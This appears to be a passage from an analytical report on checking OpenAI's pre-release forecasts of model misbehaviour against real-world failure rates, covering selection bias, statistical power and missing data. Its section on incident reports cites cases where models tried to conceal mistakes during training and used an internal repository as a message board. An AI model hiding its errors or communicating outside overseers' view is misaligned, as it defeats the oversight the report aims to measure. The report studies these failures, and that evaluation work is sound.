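The published data allow a rough version of the first half of this test. OpenAI uses Challenging Prompts in launch decisions, so selection could have biased those scores but not the April simulation. The team converted the Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts for GPT-5.4. In the nine categories that both methods cover, these forecasts were too low in seven, and the median actual rate was about 1.9 times the forecast. The simulation's forecasts were too low in six, and the median actual rate was about 1.2 times the forecast.

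Selection would produce a difference in this direction, but so would other causes. The team converted the scores using data from only three earlier models, so a small error in the fit could have a large effect. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had a measured failure rate of 0% on Challenging Prompts, which led to a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000. OpenAI had also released all three earlier models, so chance may also have improved their scores, in which case the conversion would have corrected for some of the bias.

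Detecting a selection effect by comparing only forecasts and outcomes would require far more behaviours than OpenAI tracks. The simulation's errors for GPT-5.4 vary widely, even when calculator hacking is excluded. With that much variation, a developer would need about 25 behaviours that decided the release and 25 that did not to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold selection effect, and about 120 of each for a 1.2-fold effect. The retest should need fewer behaviours because it removes the errors caused by changes in conversations and environments.

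### The missing data

OpenAI's reports on the simulation do not include the number of candidates considered for each release, the rejected candidates' scores or the categories that decided the launch. Only the developer can supply this information. Outsiders could do some of the other measurements with public conversations, but they would still need access to the rejected models. When the team used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

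Forecasts are also hard to check if the method keeps changing. OpenAI could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the outcomes because it had since changed the simulation too much. It said it would prioritise making such checks possible. The alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card, published two months later, describes a new simulation but has no section on how the GPT-5.6 forecasts turned out. A developer that kept a working copy of each old simulation could improve the method and still check earlier forecasts.

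For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another rather than with real use, so that errors in the environment would largely cancel out. It forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40% and that harmful responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. Only these two changes passed a lenient significance test, which OpenAI did not adjust for the number of categories. Because OpenAI singled them out for being significant, the true changes are probably smaller, another case of the winner's curse.

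Incident reports can't fill these gaps. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaviour under a voluntary framework, which sets a deadline of six business days for cases that need no further investigation. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the first six cases included models that tried to conceal mistakes during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and models that used an internal software repository as a message board. Some of these cases happened before release, and a list of incidents doesn't show how many similar tasks went well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

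Incident reports may still be the best evidence about very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. If developers reported the number of comparable tasks along with each incident, outsiders could estimate how rare such failures are.
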